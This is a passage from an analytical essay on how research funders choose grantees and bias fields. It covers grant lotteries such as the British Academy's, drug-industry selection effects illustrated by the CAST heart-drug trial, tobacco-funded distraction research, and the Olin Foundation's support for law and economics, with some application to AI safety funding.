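The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 it has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 and last up to two years. Fellows of the Academy judge whether each application meets a quality threshold, and all those that do enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that around 60 per cent have passed in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent. If 60 per cent passed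 again, each application in the draw had about a one-in-three chance of an award.

Critics object that a lottery ignores what reviewers know. This is a weak objection to the Swiss method, which draws lots only when reviewers' scores fail to separate proposals, but a stronger one to the Academy's, which draws from the best 60 per cent of applications. The Academy's draw gives an outstanding application the same chance as a slightly above-average one, although the NIH evidence suggests that reviewers can often tell them apart. The Academy may still be right to accept this loss, since an elaborate ranking is hard to justify for grants of £10,000.

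### Who applied and who won

Applications to the Academy's scheme rose by about 70 per cent, from around 600 a round to over 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 19 per cent of applications, up from 13 per cent, and received 17 per cent of awards, up from 11 per cent. Black and Black British researchers submitted 4 per cent of applications, up from 3 per cent, and received 3 per cent of awards, up from 2 per cent. Independent scholars and researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London together received 87 per cent of awards, up from 85 per cent.

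The rise in Asian and Asian British applicants' share of awards seems to have come mostly from the rise in their share of applications. Before the lottery, they submitted 13 per cent of applications and received 11 per cent of awards, a ratio of 0.85. Had that ratio stayed the same, the increase in applications alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16 per cent. Their actual share was 17 per cent, so the draw itself, or fairer treatment by reviewers, can account for only about 1 point of the 6-point rise, and rounding alone could produce a difference of that size.

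Applications might have risen for reasons unrelated to the lottery, so the latest evaluation, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025), compares the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes. Like the Howard Hughes study, it compares changes over time. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the switch added about 500 applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, and at universities both inside and outside the Russell Group, a set of large research universities. The increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

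These findings come from a conference abstract, and Emond works for the Academy. The abstract also says that the number of white applicants "declined disproportionately", which contradicts the rise in every group unless it refers to their share. The comparison assumes that interest in small grants and in fellowships would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The Academy wanted the new process to take applicants less time, so some people may have applied because it was easier. A funder could have made applying easier without a lottery.

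A lottery might attract weak proposals from people who hope to be lucky. The Academy's pass rate has stayed near 60 per cent even with many more applications, which is some evidence that this hasn't happened, though assessors may have relaxed their standard as applications increased. A funder also has to pay for screening every extra proposal. A German foundation for innovation in higher education has tried holding the draw first and sending only the drawn proposals to peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports more women among applicants and winners, and lower estimated costs. Under this arrangement, reviewers assess fewer proposals but still make the final decision.

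Results elsewhere in Britain were weaker. The Natural Environment Research Council introduced partial randomisation in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. UKRI (2025) found some evidence that the scheme was less biased than its predecessors against women, disabled researchers and ethnic minorities, but the difference was small and depended heavily on which names were drawn.

Much less is known about the research that lotteries produce. From 2013 to 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany chose some projects from a vetted pool by jury and others by lottery. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that the grantees became more diverse, with more women and early-career researchers, and that the two groups of projects did equally well in numbers of publications and patent applications. This is evidence against the claim that lotteries waste reviewers' knowledge, but these counts can't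 show whether the jury picked more of the rare projects that change a field.

### A wider pool of applicants and more varied research

The Academy's figures describe people and universities, so they do not show that the funded projects cover more topics or use more varied methods. Newcomers may bring new questions, and Thomas and colleagues mention a possible gain in the "diversity of ideas", but they did not measure it. An applicant from a university that has never won a grant may propose the same project an Oxford applicant would have proposed. The Academy could test for a change by sorting its applications by topic and comparing the topic entropy of received and funded applications before and after 2022.

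If a lottery awards enough grants, they will be about as diverse as the proposals it draws from. Suppose that 70 per cent of the proposals that pass the screen are on one topic and 10 per cent are on each of three others, which gives an entropy score of 0.68. A panel that preferred the popular topic might give it 85 per cent of the grants and each of the others 5 per cent, for a score of 0.42. The lottery's grants would be more diverse than that panel's, but less diverse than those of a panel that deliberately spread its money across topics. The lottery also cannot fund topics that the screen removed or that nobody proposed.

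Lotteries might do more for researchers who expect the funder to dislike their conclusions. In the earlier example, a critic did not apply because she expected a 6 per cent chance of success and applying took effort worth 10 per cent of a grant. If a lottery funds one in three of the proposals that pass the screen, she applies as long as she thinks she has more than a 30 per cent chance of passing. She has to convince reviewers that her work is competent, but pleasing them further does not improve her chances. If she expects only a 20 per cent chance of passing because reviewers regard her whole approach as misguided, she still will not apply.

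How much a lottery can change therefore depends on the screen. Chance makes only the second step, the lottery, less open to unconscious bias, though the Academy says this of its whole process. A funder could set a low threshold, or ask reviewers to reject a proposal only for a specific error. Either would let in more unusual work, but also more bad work.

### When chance beats expert choice

*Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2017) uses a computer simulation to examine when a funder would learn more by choosing projects at random. It adapts a model by the philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon that represents a field as a landscape, where each point is a possible project and neighbouring points are similar projects. The height of a point is the project's significance, meaning how much the field would gain from completing it. Researchers see only nearby projects and tend to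 move uphill.

Avin added a central funder and let the landscape change. Once someone completes a project, its height drops sharply, because repeating a discovery has little value. Similar projects also lose some of their novelty. An important discovery can create new hills elsewhere by opening questions that nobody could have asked before. When grants end, their holders compete with newcomers for money.

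An early version of the model compared four ways of choosing projects. As a benchmark, an all-knowing funder picked the projects with the greatest true significance. The other rules favoured past success, favoured people who already had funding, or chose at random. Choosing by past success did slightly better than choosing at random on small landscapes, but much worse on large ones. In the 2017 version, Avin found that funding with a random element significantly outperformed peer review on large landscapes. According to *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, he concluded that a combination of peer review and lottery makes a scientific community most productive.

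A small example shows why the size of the landscape matters. Suppose a funder can pay for four projects. Its panel knows two approaches, and the first project on each is worth 8 units of knowledge. Each completed project halves the value of the next one on the same approach. Of the many unfamiliar approaches, one in five is worth 30 and the rest are worth nothing, for an average of 6, but the panel cannot tell which are which.

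| Method | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The panel chooses all four projects | 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| A draw among unfamiliar approaches fills all four places | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 |
| The panel chooses two and a draw fills the other two | 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 = 28 |

The panel should choose the first two projects, because each is worth 8 and a project chosen by draw is worth 6. After that, further projects on the familiar approaches are worth only 4 each, so the draw is the better choice. A funder that could afford only two projects should not hold a draw. If the panel already knew nearly every approach, as it would on a small landscape, a draw would find few new ones.

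The combined method is risky because there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both draws produce nothing, leaving a total of only 16. But a lucky draw is worth more than the table shows, because the panel can then see the approach and fund its next project, which is worth 15.

The advantage of chance in the example depends on the panel being unable to judge unfamiliar approaches. If reviewers could judge them even slightly better than a coin toss, the funder should reserve two places for those approaches and let the reviewers fill them. Avin's result also depends on how far reviewers can see, which he varied in one of his experiments. The medical school experiment gives some empirical support for assuming that reviewers undervalue very novel work, but it can't establish by how much. No one knows how large the landscape of a real field is, either.

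Real lotteries also differ from the example, where the unfamiliar approaches enter the draw directly. The Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand draw only from proposals that reviewers have already approved. If reviewers reject the unfamiliar approaches first, the draw includes only the two that the panel already knew, and the funder gives up expert judgement without exploring anything new.

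### Lotteries in AI safety

It is unclear whether any AI safety funder has chosen grantees by lottery. The funders described so far rely on people to make the final choice.

AI safety resembles Avin's large landscape in that nobody knows which approaches will work. A lottery would best suit small grants to newcomers, where many plausible applicants have short records and are hard to tell apart. It would suit a multi-million-dollar grant to a new laboratory much less well, because there may be only two or three applicants and a bad choice is expensive. Reviewers would also have to remove proposals that could make AI systems more dangerous, so the funder's view of the risks would affect which proposals entered the lottery.

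A lottery would also make it easier to test whether grants discourage criticism, because winners and losers in a fair draw differ only by chance. Suppose 100 researchers win and 100 lose, and within three years 20 per cent of the losers but only 10 per cent of the winners publish something critical of the funder. The 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it would be just large enough to suggest that the money had discouraged criticism. The true effect could be larger, because some losers would leave the field and publish nothing.

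Such a comparison would measure the effect of the money, not the merits of lotteries. To measure those merits, a funder would have to assign whole rounds or programmes at random to a lottery or a panel. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and Hind, 2023) examines whether such trials are feasible. Most AI safety funders would need many years to run enough rounds.

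## Drug company funding and biased results from honest researchers

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product gains from a favorable result, while reviewers at a public agency usually have no stake in how a study comes out. Medical researchers have compared thousands of trials to find out how much this matters. Part of the bias they found may come from industrial selection, in which companies fund honest researchers whose methods already suit them.

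### The heart-rhythm drugs

In the 1970s many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test drugs for this. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes the two ends of the debate. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether fewer of them died. Lown warned in 1979 that common arrhythmia drugs could sometimes make the condition worse. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful, and measured how well a drug suppressed irregular beats. This was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Measuring it took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

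Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate these drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker said that measuring whether a drug prevented cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not present. Researchers like Morganroth published a great deal with company money, and later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. The quick measure gradually became the default, even for researchers without company funding.

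The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then paid for a trial that counted deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrolment began in June 1987. The investigators first gave patients a drug openly, then randomly assigned only those who responded to receive either a drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already done well on the quick measure. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

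| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch also reports the total deaths, which amount to 8.3 per cent of patients on a drug and 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands, because doctors prescribed them so widely.

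Holman and Bruner argue that company money did not corrupt these researchers. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, and many company-funded researchers had leading roles in CAST. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye called CAST's results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

The history can't show that selection alone caused the disaster. The quick measure was cheap, so it might have spread without company money. Companies also cancelled Winkle's contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Other researchers could have seen this and adjusted their work to avoid losing their own contracts.

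### A simulation with incorruptible researchers

To find out whether selection could bias a field on its own, Holman and Bruner simulated researchers whom money cannot influence. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which 20 researchers compare two treatments. In their version, one treatment is a drug with a true success rate of 45 per cent, and the other is no drug, with a true success rate of 50 per cent. The simulation works like this:

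1. In each round, every researcher tests the treatment she currently thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
2. Researchers have different methods for judging success. Each researcher's success rate with the drug, pᵢ, comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 and a variance of σ². A larger σ² means more varied methods. Her success rate without the drug varies around 0.50 in the same way.
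3. The sponsor funds every researcher for whom pᵢ > 0.45 + T. If T is 0.03, it funds those whose methods give the drug a success rate above 48 per cent.
4. Researchers start with 50 to 100 trials per round, and funding adds F more.
5. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer replaces her and copies the method of researcher k with probability Eₖ / ΣEₙ, where Eₖ is the number of trials that k runs per round and the sum covers all the existing researchers.

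Varied methods made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, even without a sponsor. A sponsor with F = 20 reduced that likelihood further, and one with F = 100 reduced it more. The sponsor had no influence when all researchers used the same method, because it could not favor some methods over others.

To see how this happens, suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Cara, each test a drug on 100 patients a year. Half of patients recover without the drug, whichever researcher's method is used. With the drug, the recovery rate is 39 per cent using Ana's method, 45 per cent using Ben's and 51 per cent using Cara's. A sponsor then pays Cara to test another 400 patients. Later Ana retires, and a newcomer copies Cara's method and tests 100 patients without sponsorship.

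| Stage | Patients, Ana's method | Patients, Ben's method | Patients, Cara's method | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor arrives | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45.0% |
| The sponsor funds Cara | 100 | 100 | 500 | 48.4% |
| A newcomer replaces Ana | 0 | 100 | 600 | 50.1% |

The drug at first looks 5 points worse than no treatment and ends up looking very slightly better, even though nobody changed a result. Cara's method gave 51 per cent from the beginning. The newcomer had a five-in-six chance of copying her, as he did, because she was testing five times as many patients as Ben when Ana retired.

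A reader who gave each method equal weight would undo the sponsor's first effect, because the average of 39, 45 and 51 is still 45. Equal weighting would not fully undo the second effect, because once Ana's method has disappeared, the average of the remaining two is 48.

Public funding can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added an agency to their simulations that funds researchers who run more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 trials on her own and 20 more with the sponsor's money qualifies, while an equally able colleague who runs 60 without the sponsor's money does not. This policy made the field less accurate. When the agency ignored the trials that the sponsor had paid for, its funding made the field more accurate. Many company-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also held NIH grants.

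Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real sponsor knows in advance which researchers' methods will favour it. They built a model in which the sponsor has to learn this. The sponsor starts out knowing nothing about the 100 scientists it can fund. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it favours those whose earlier results suited it. It still prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied enough, it could lead them to agree on the opposite. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random partly protected the field, because the scientists' methods then had to vary more for the sponsor to mislead them.

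This supports lotteries only modestly. Unfunded scientists produce no results in the model, so the random funder helps partly by paying for research that would not otherwise exist. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not simulate a funder that chose on merit, so they could not compare random and merit-based funding directly. Their model also leaves out the screening that limits what real lotteries can change.

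### Bias across thousands of drug trials

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues compared company-sponsored research with other research in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, each of which compared studies of drugs or medical devices based on who sponsored them. Together the papers include more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

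Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in independent studies, so someone who read only the conclusions would be more likely to be misled. The evidence on harms came from four papers and was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

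*Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, mistakenly gives the first of these figures as "about 30 times more likely" instead of about 30 per cent.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company-sponsored studies were less rigorous by the usual standards. They found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, meaning that people in the trial did not know who was receiving which treatment. Differences in the standard measures of quality therefore could not explain why these studies were more favourable.

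The choice of comparison is one possible explanation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A rigorous trial can show that a new drug beats a placebo even if a competitor's older drug works better, so the company can get a favourable result without asking anyone to alter the data.

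Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto go too far when they infer from the good quality scores that misconduct isn't the source of the bias, because published papers may not reveal what a company has left out. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard about 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain. Seven had never been published, and internal documents showed that the company published results selectively. In some published trials, the researchers had replaced the main outcome they had planned to report with a statistically significant one. Quality scores would not reliably detect these practices, so the Cochrane figures may reflect both selection and direct control.

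These figures also don't prove that sponsorship changed the results, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. Comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors would help rule this out.

### Sponsors also choose the questions

A sponsor can affect what a field knows by choosing which questions to fund, even if it doesn't influence the answers. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a review of 36 studies, 19 of which found that companies tend to fund research on things they can sell. Food companies typically fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product, and less often fund research on whole diets. About 40 per cent of projects with food-industry sponsors concerned physical activity, and about 10 per cent concerned highly processed foods. Coca-Cola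 was one of only two sponsors that published enough detail to analyse.

Companies naturally study their own products, and the harm depends on whether anyone else pays for research on the questions they neglect. If a company adds 40 studies of exercise to a field that already has 60 studies of diet, diet's share of the field falls from 100 to 60 per cent, but researchers lose nothing they had before. If half of the diet researchers instead switch to exercise to get the money, the field loses half of its work on diet. Most of the studies that measured research topics recorded who funded what at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish these two situations. Ten others used researchers' accounts of their experiences, which linked company funding to a shift towards applied work with commercial uses.

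### The tobacco companies' strategy

Much of the evidence about tobacco comes from the companies' own files. According to *The ‘snowball effect’*, American lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of internal documents. Researchers can use these to study what the companies intended, whereas they usually have to guess other sponsors' intentions.

Five tobacco companies funded research through an organisation called the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, who studies industry influence and co-wrote both the Cochrane and Sydney reviews, told the National Academies workshop that the center's projects without peer review focused on secondhand smoke, and that the companies used them in court. The much larger group of peer-reviewed projects focused on other questions, such as whether gases from carpets were harmful or whether an office plant improved the air.

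Bero calls the peer-reviewed work that the tobacco industry funded "distracting research". A study of carpet gases may be sound, and the researchers may sincerely want to know the answer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto give the similar example of the industry's support for research on the genetic causes of cancer. The companies benefited when scientists and the public paid attention to possible causes of illness other than smoking.

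Such funding can even increase topic diversity as measured by entropy. Suppose indoor-air research starts with 80 studies of smoke and 20 of carpets, and a sponsor pays for 60 more on carpets. Each topic now has 80 studies, and the entropy score rises from 0.72 to the maximum of 1. Entropy doesn't account for how important each topic is, so the score rises even though the new studies are a distraction.

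Tobacco companies also interfered more directly. Bero and her colleague Quinn Grundy write in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that the industry used its money to suppress research that did not support its interests. It also tried to influence standards of evidence, arguing that researchers should require a larger effect before accepting that something was harmful. But a small increase in risk can matter when many people face it. An exposure that raises annual deaths from 10 to 12 per 100,000 would kill an extra 1,000 people a year in a population of 50 million.

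Tobacco companies deliberately planned how to use research to protect their business. The heart-drug companies did not need such a plan to bias research. In Holman and Bruner's model, a sponsor only has to prefer researchers whose results suit it, and may sincerely believe that its drug works. In both cases, an outsider who checked individual studies could still find many of them sound.

### Which remedies work against selection

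Sunita Sah, who researches the psychology of conflicts of interest, told the National Academies workshop that when a paper discloses who funded it, readers often ignore the disclosure or discount the findings inconsistently, because they do not know how large the bias is. Busy readers may even trust the paper more, because they take the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah found that disclosure works best when it leads researchers to turn down money that would create a conflict of interest, so that they can declare they have none.

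*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, an article about research on secondhand smoke, recommends that journals also make authors disclose the sponsor's role in the research and writing, which could expose direct control. A notice on Cara's papers would warn readers about her funding, but the newcomer who copied her method has no funding to disclose.

Leading medical journals require trial registration, in which researchers publicly state which outcomes they will measure before they know the results. Registration makes missing trials and switched outcomes easier to spot, so it would help in a case like gabapentin. But the heart researchers could have registered the suppression of irregular beats as their outcome, measured it faithfully and published every result, and the drugs would have looked just as good. In a case like that, registration can help only indirectly, by giving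 outsiders a list of the outcomes that each sponsor prefers to measure.

Pooled funds deal with selection more directly, because companies pay into a common pot and someone else chooses the researchers. But it is hard to get companies to take part on those terms. Bero had worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and companies withdrew their money from both. Sah described a hospital whose doctors applied to a central fund without knowing which company's money they would receive. After making an award, the hospital told the doctor which company had paid and required the doctor to write a thank-you note. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, but it would need legislation.

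Even a pooled fund could reproduce the bias if it rewarded researchers for work that companies had made possible. Holman and Bruner propose ignoring company-funded work when assessing applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a funder could reliably identify this work, because researchers' disclosures are often incomplete. The rule would also penalise good scientists whose best work had a commercial sponsor.

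Regulators could instead require everyone to use the same method. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence by reducing the variety of methods. Similarly, a sponsor in the simulation has no power if all methods are identical. Requiring one method also makes the choice of method much more important. The manufacturers' conference on heart drugs was about what the FDA should accept as evidence. If the FDA had required everyone to measure irregular beats, they would all have made the same mistake.

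Independent replication counteracts selection only if the second team uses a different method. In 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* began to require an independent statistical analysis when a sponsor had taken part in analysing the data. This can catch errors and manipulation, but a statistician who reanalysed a study of irregular heartbeats would still learn nothing about deaths. CAST succeeded because it measured deaths, which the popular method had left out. It also needed a public funder willing to pay for a slower and more expensive test.

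Public money can pay for such tests before a mistaken method becomes established. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments and non-profit organisations funded nearly all the trials of plasma from recovered patients. Grundy told the workshop that the trials she studied all appeared in prominent journals, although many found no benefit. The urgency of the pandemic may partly explain why these journals published trials that found no benefit.

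### Funders with nothing to sell

Philanthropists who fund AI safety usually have no product whose sales depend on the results. AI companies do, so they resemble drug companies more closely. But the calculation in Holman and Bruner's model would be the same for any sponsor who prefers certain methods, even if that preference came from a belief about the world rather than a financial interest.

Suppose a philanthropist thinks that AI systems are likely to deceive their developers. Some researchers look for deception by putting systems in artificial situations that encourage lying, and others examine records of ordinary use. The first method will probably find more deception. If the philanthropist finds that method more convincing and funds it generously, researchers who use it will publish more and train more newcomers. The field could then come to believe that deception is more common than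 it is, even if everyone reported their findings accurately. A philanthropist who doubted the danger could lead the field to underestimate it by funding only the second method.

Bero (2018), in *Influences on Evidence*, warns against treating beliefs as conflicts of interest, arguing that all researchers have beliefs and experiences that influence their choice of topic and approach. She and Grundy compare industry money to a megaphone that amplifies views the sponsor already agrees with. A philanthropist's grants can also amplify views, but the evidence that money biases medical research concerns sponsors with a financial stake. The Cochrane figures therefore don't estimate how much a philanthropist's beliefs might bias AI safety research.

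Philanthropists should be easier to correct than drug companies because they have no commercial motive. A company may lose a profitable drug if a trial like CAST goes badly, whereas a philanthropist who wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to find out if a favoured method doesn't work. That reason is weaker for a philanthropist who aims to promote a particular school of thought, as the Olin Foundation did in American law schools.

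Drug companies, however, have competitors who profit from exposing a bad product. Philanthropists who share a view of AI risk have no similar incentive to test one another's favourite methods. An AI safety equivalent of CAST would also be harder to design, because researchers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. They must rely on surrogate endpoints, such as how a system behaves in a test, and may not find out for years whether these predict catastrophes.

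## The Olin Foundation and the rise of law and economics

The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative American grant-maker, wanted lawyers and judges to think more like economists. From the 1970s until it closed in 2005, it supported law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to answer legal questions. Unlike a drug company, it had no product whose sales depended on research. Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, describes the foundation's campaign in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

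Courts often have to decide whether someone took enough care. On the economic view, people must take a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If a guard rail removes a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 injury, it prevents an expected harm of $5,000. A factory owner who doesn't install the rail is negligent if it costs $3,000, but not if it costs $8,000. Similar arithmetic applies to crime. If one offender in ten has to pay a $1,000 fine, the average offender pays $100, so the fine won't deter someone who gains $200 from the offence.

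### A field chosen for its likely conclusions

Economists can use this reasoning to defend regulation as well as to attack it, and Teles notes that many of the field's most prestigious scholars are quite liberal. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) quotes his explanation that conservative foundations funded the field anyway because they saw in it "a powerful critique of state intervention in the economy" and a way to gain a foothold in elite law schools. James Piereson, who ran the Olin Foundation, once said he saw the programmes as "a way into the law schools", according to Militarist Monitor's critical profile, *John M. Olin Foundation*.

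Early law and economics leaned strongly towards free markets, so a donor who disliked regulation could pay scholars in the field to follow their own methods and expect to like most of the results. This resembles industrial selection, except that the Olin Foundation chose a whole discipline to fund.

The Olin Foundation made its first grant in law and economics in 1974, giving $100,000 to a centre at the University of Miami run by the legal scholar Henry Manne, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The Roundtable, a donors' association that admires Olin's work, reports in *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* that the foundation spent more than $68 million on the field between 1977 and 2002, or about $2.7 million a year. According to a third Roundtable account, about $50 million went to scholarship within law schools and $20 million to individual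 research and special programmes.

Olin concentrated on leading scholars at elite universities, where a professor with a weak record would have persuaded few colleagues. It paid for professors, graduate students, conferences and books, and for centres at Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Columbia, among others. Some fellowships let people with graduate degrees in economics train as lawyers. Others funded one or two years at a law school for conservatives and moderates who hoped to become law professors. Teles thought in 2008 that it was too early to judge the fellowships for aspiring professors, and that their effect would be hard to separate from law schools' growing willingness to hire conservatives.

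The foundation funded its grantees for many years. Harvard's centre began in 1985, and Harvard Law School (2003) announced another $10 million for research, fellowships and speakers 18 years later. Stanford's programme began in 1987 and received $8.2 million in all, according to Stanford Law School's *LAW AND ECONOMICS PROGRAM RECEIVES $3 MILLION GIFT*. By the time of the final $3 million, the programme had produced 296 working papers and awarded 369 research grants. The earlier $5.2 million came while Olin could still decide whether to give more, so Stanford's scholars had some reason to care what the foundation thought of their work.

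That reason disappeared when the foundation closed. *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund* (Sommerfeld, 2001) reports that John Olin, who died in 1982, had not wanted the foundation to last forever, partly because he had seen foundations started by other conservatives become more liberal. Closing it protected his intentions, but also meant that it could no longer refuse to renew a grant. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* was still offering research grants and fellowships in the 2024–25 academic year.

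The field did not develop quite as Olin would have liked. Teles observed, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that moderate liberals increasingly dominated it and that it became more mathematical, and so less useful to non-economists. The foundation kept funding it anyway, which is good evidence that it did not demand particular conclusions. But this freedom mainly benefited scholars who used economics. A gifted legal historian who thought cost-benefit analysis was the wrong way to judge labour law would have found little funding to apply for.

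Some law professors opposed law and economics from the start. Henry Farrell writes in Crooked Timber (2009) that it took hold despite them, with Olin programmes even at law schools that were not conservative, such as Berkeley's. Manne had already found a way to attract sceptics in the early 1970s, when he paid law professors $1,000 each, plus expenses and "some very fancy meals", to attend a summer course in economics (Parloff 2008).

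### What an economics course did to judges

Manne's centre also taught judges through his Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The centre paid for at least two weeks at a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, but classes sometimes ran from 9 a.m. until after 10 p.m. The lecturers included the free-market advocate Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson.

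Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course changed judges' decisions. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version as Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026). Olin supported Manne's centre, but the donors the researchers name are companies such as Exxon, General Electric and Pfizer. Their results are therefore about the course, not Olin's programmes in law schools.

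Ash and colleagues compared judges who attended the economics course in different years. Comparing attendees with judges who never went would be misleading, because judges who sign up for such a course may already like economics. The centre invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue.

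Like the Howard Hughes study, this one compares changes over time. If one judge attends in 1980 and a second judge on the same court attends in 1984, the second judge's votes from 1981 to 1983 suggest how the first judge's would have changed without the course. Courts assign most cases at random, so the two judges should be hearing similar ones. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

Y = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + γ · After + controls,

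where After is 1 once the judge has attended and γ is the effect of the course. The second judge eventually attends too, so this comparison can't measure long-term effects. Judges who had already attended also serve as comparisons, which works only if the course's effect on them had stopped changing.

To measure economic language in judges' opinions, the researchers started with terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges rarely use these exact terms, so the researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. They then measured how close the words in each opinion were to the economic terms.

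The table shows their main short-term estimates, with confidence intervals that follow from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
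| Length of sentence | +20% | about 0 to 43% |

The sentencing figures come from trial courts between 1992 and 2003. Prison became 8 percentage points more likely for crimes unrelated to drugs and 5 points more likely for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes could be due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect this difference with Friedman's support for legalising drugs, but the 3-point gap is well within the margin of error.

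The regulatory result has a more serious weakness, because in three of the four versions of the analysis judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. This earlier shift disappears when the researchers account for how many of a judge's colleagues had taken the course, but they concede that some judges may have been growing more conservative anyway. The language and regulatory effects also do not hold up when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. An appendix gives 87 per cent as the average rate of votes against these agencies, which would leave most judges little room for a 16-point rise. The label may be reversed, but without a reliable average it is hard to say how large the change was relative to judges' usual behaviour.

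When Manne raised money, he stressed antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. He wrote to eleven large companies, and each sent $10,000. A working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), reported that trained judges favoured weaker antitrust enforcement. However, the later manuscript's main comparison includes only about 100 antitrust cases and finds mostly imprecise effects, and the published abstract omits the claim. The evidence is therefore weakest on the subject Manne stressed to donors.

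Ash and colleagues also calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40 per cent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. The 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true contribution could easily be zero.

### A missing viewpoint, or bought influence

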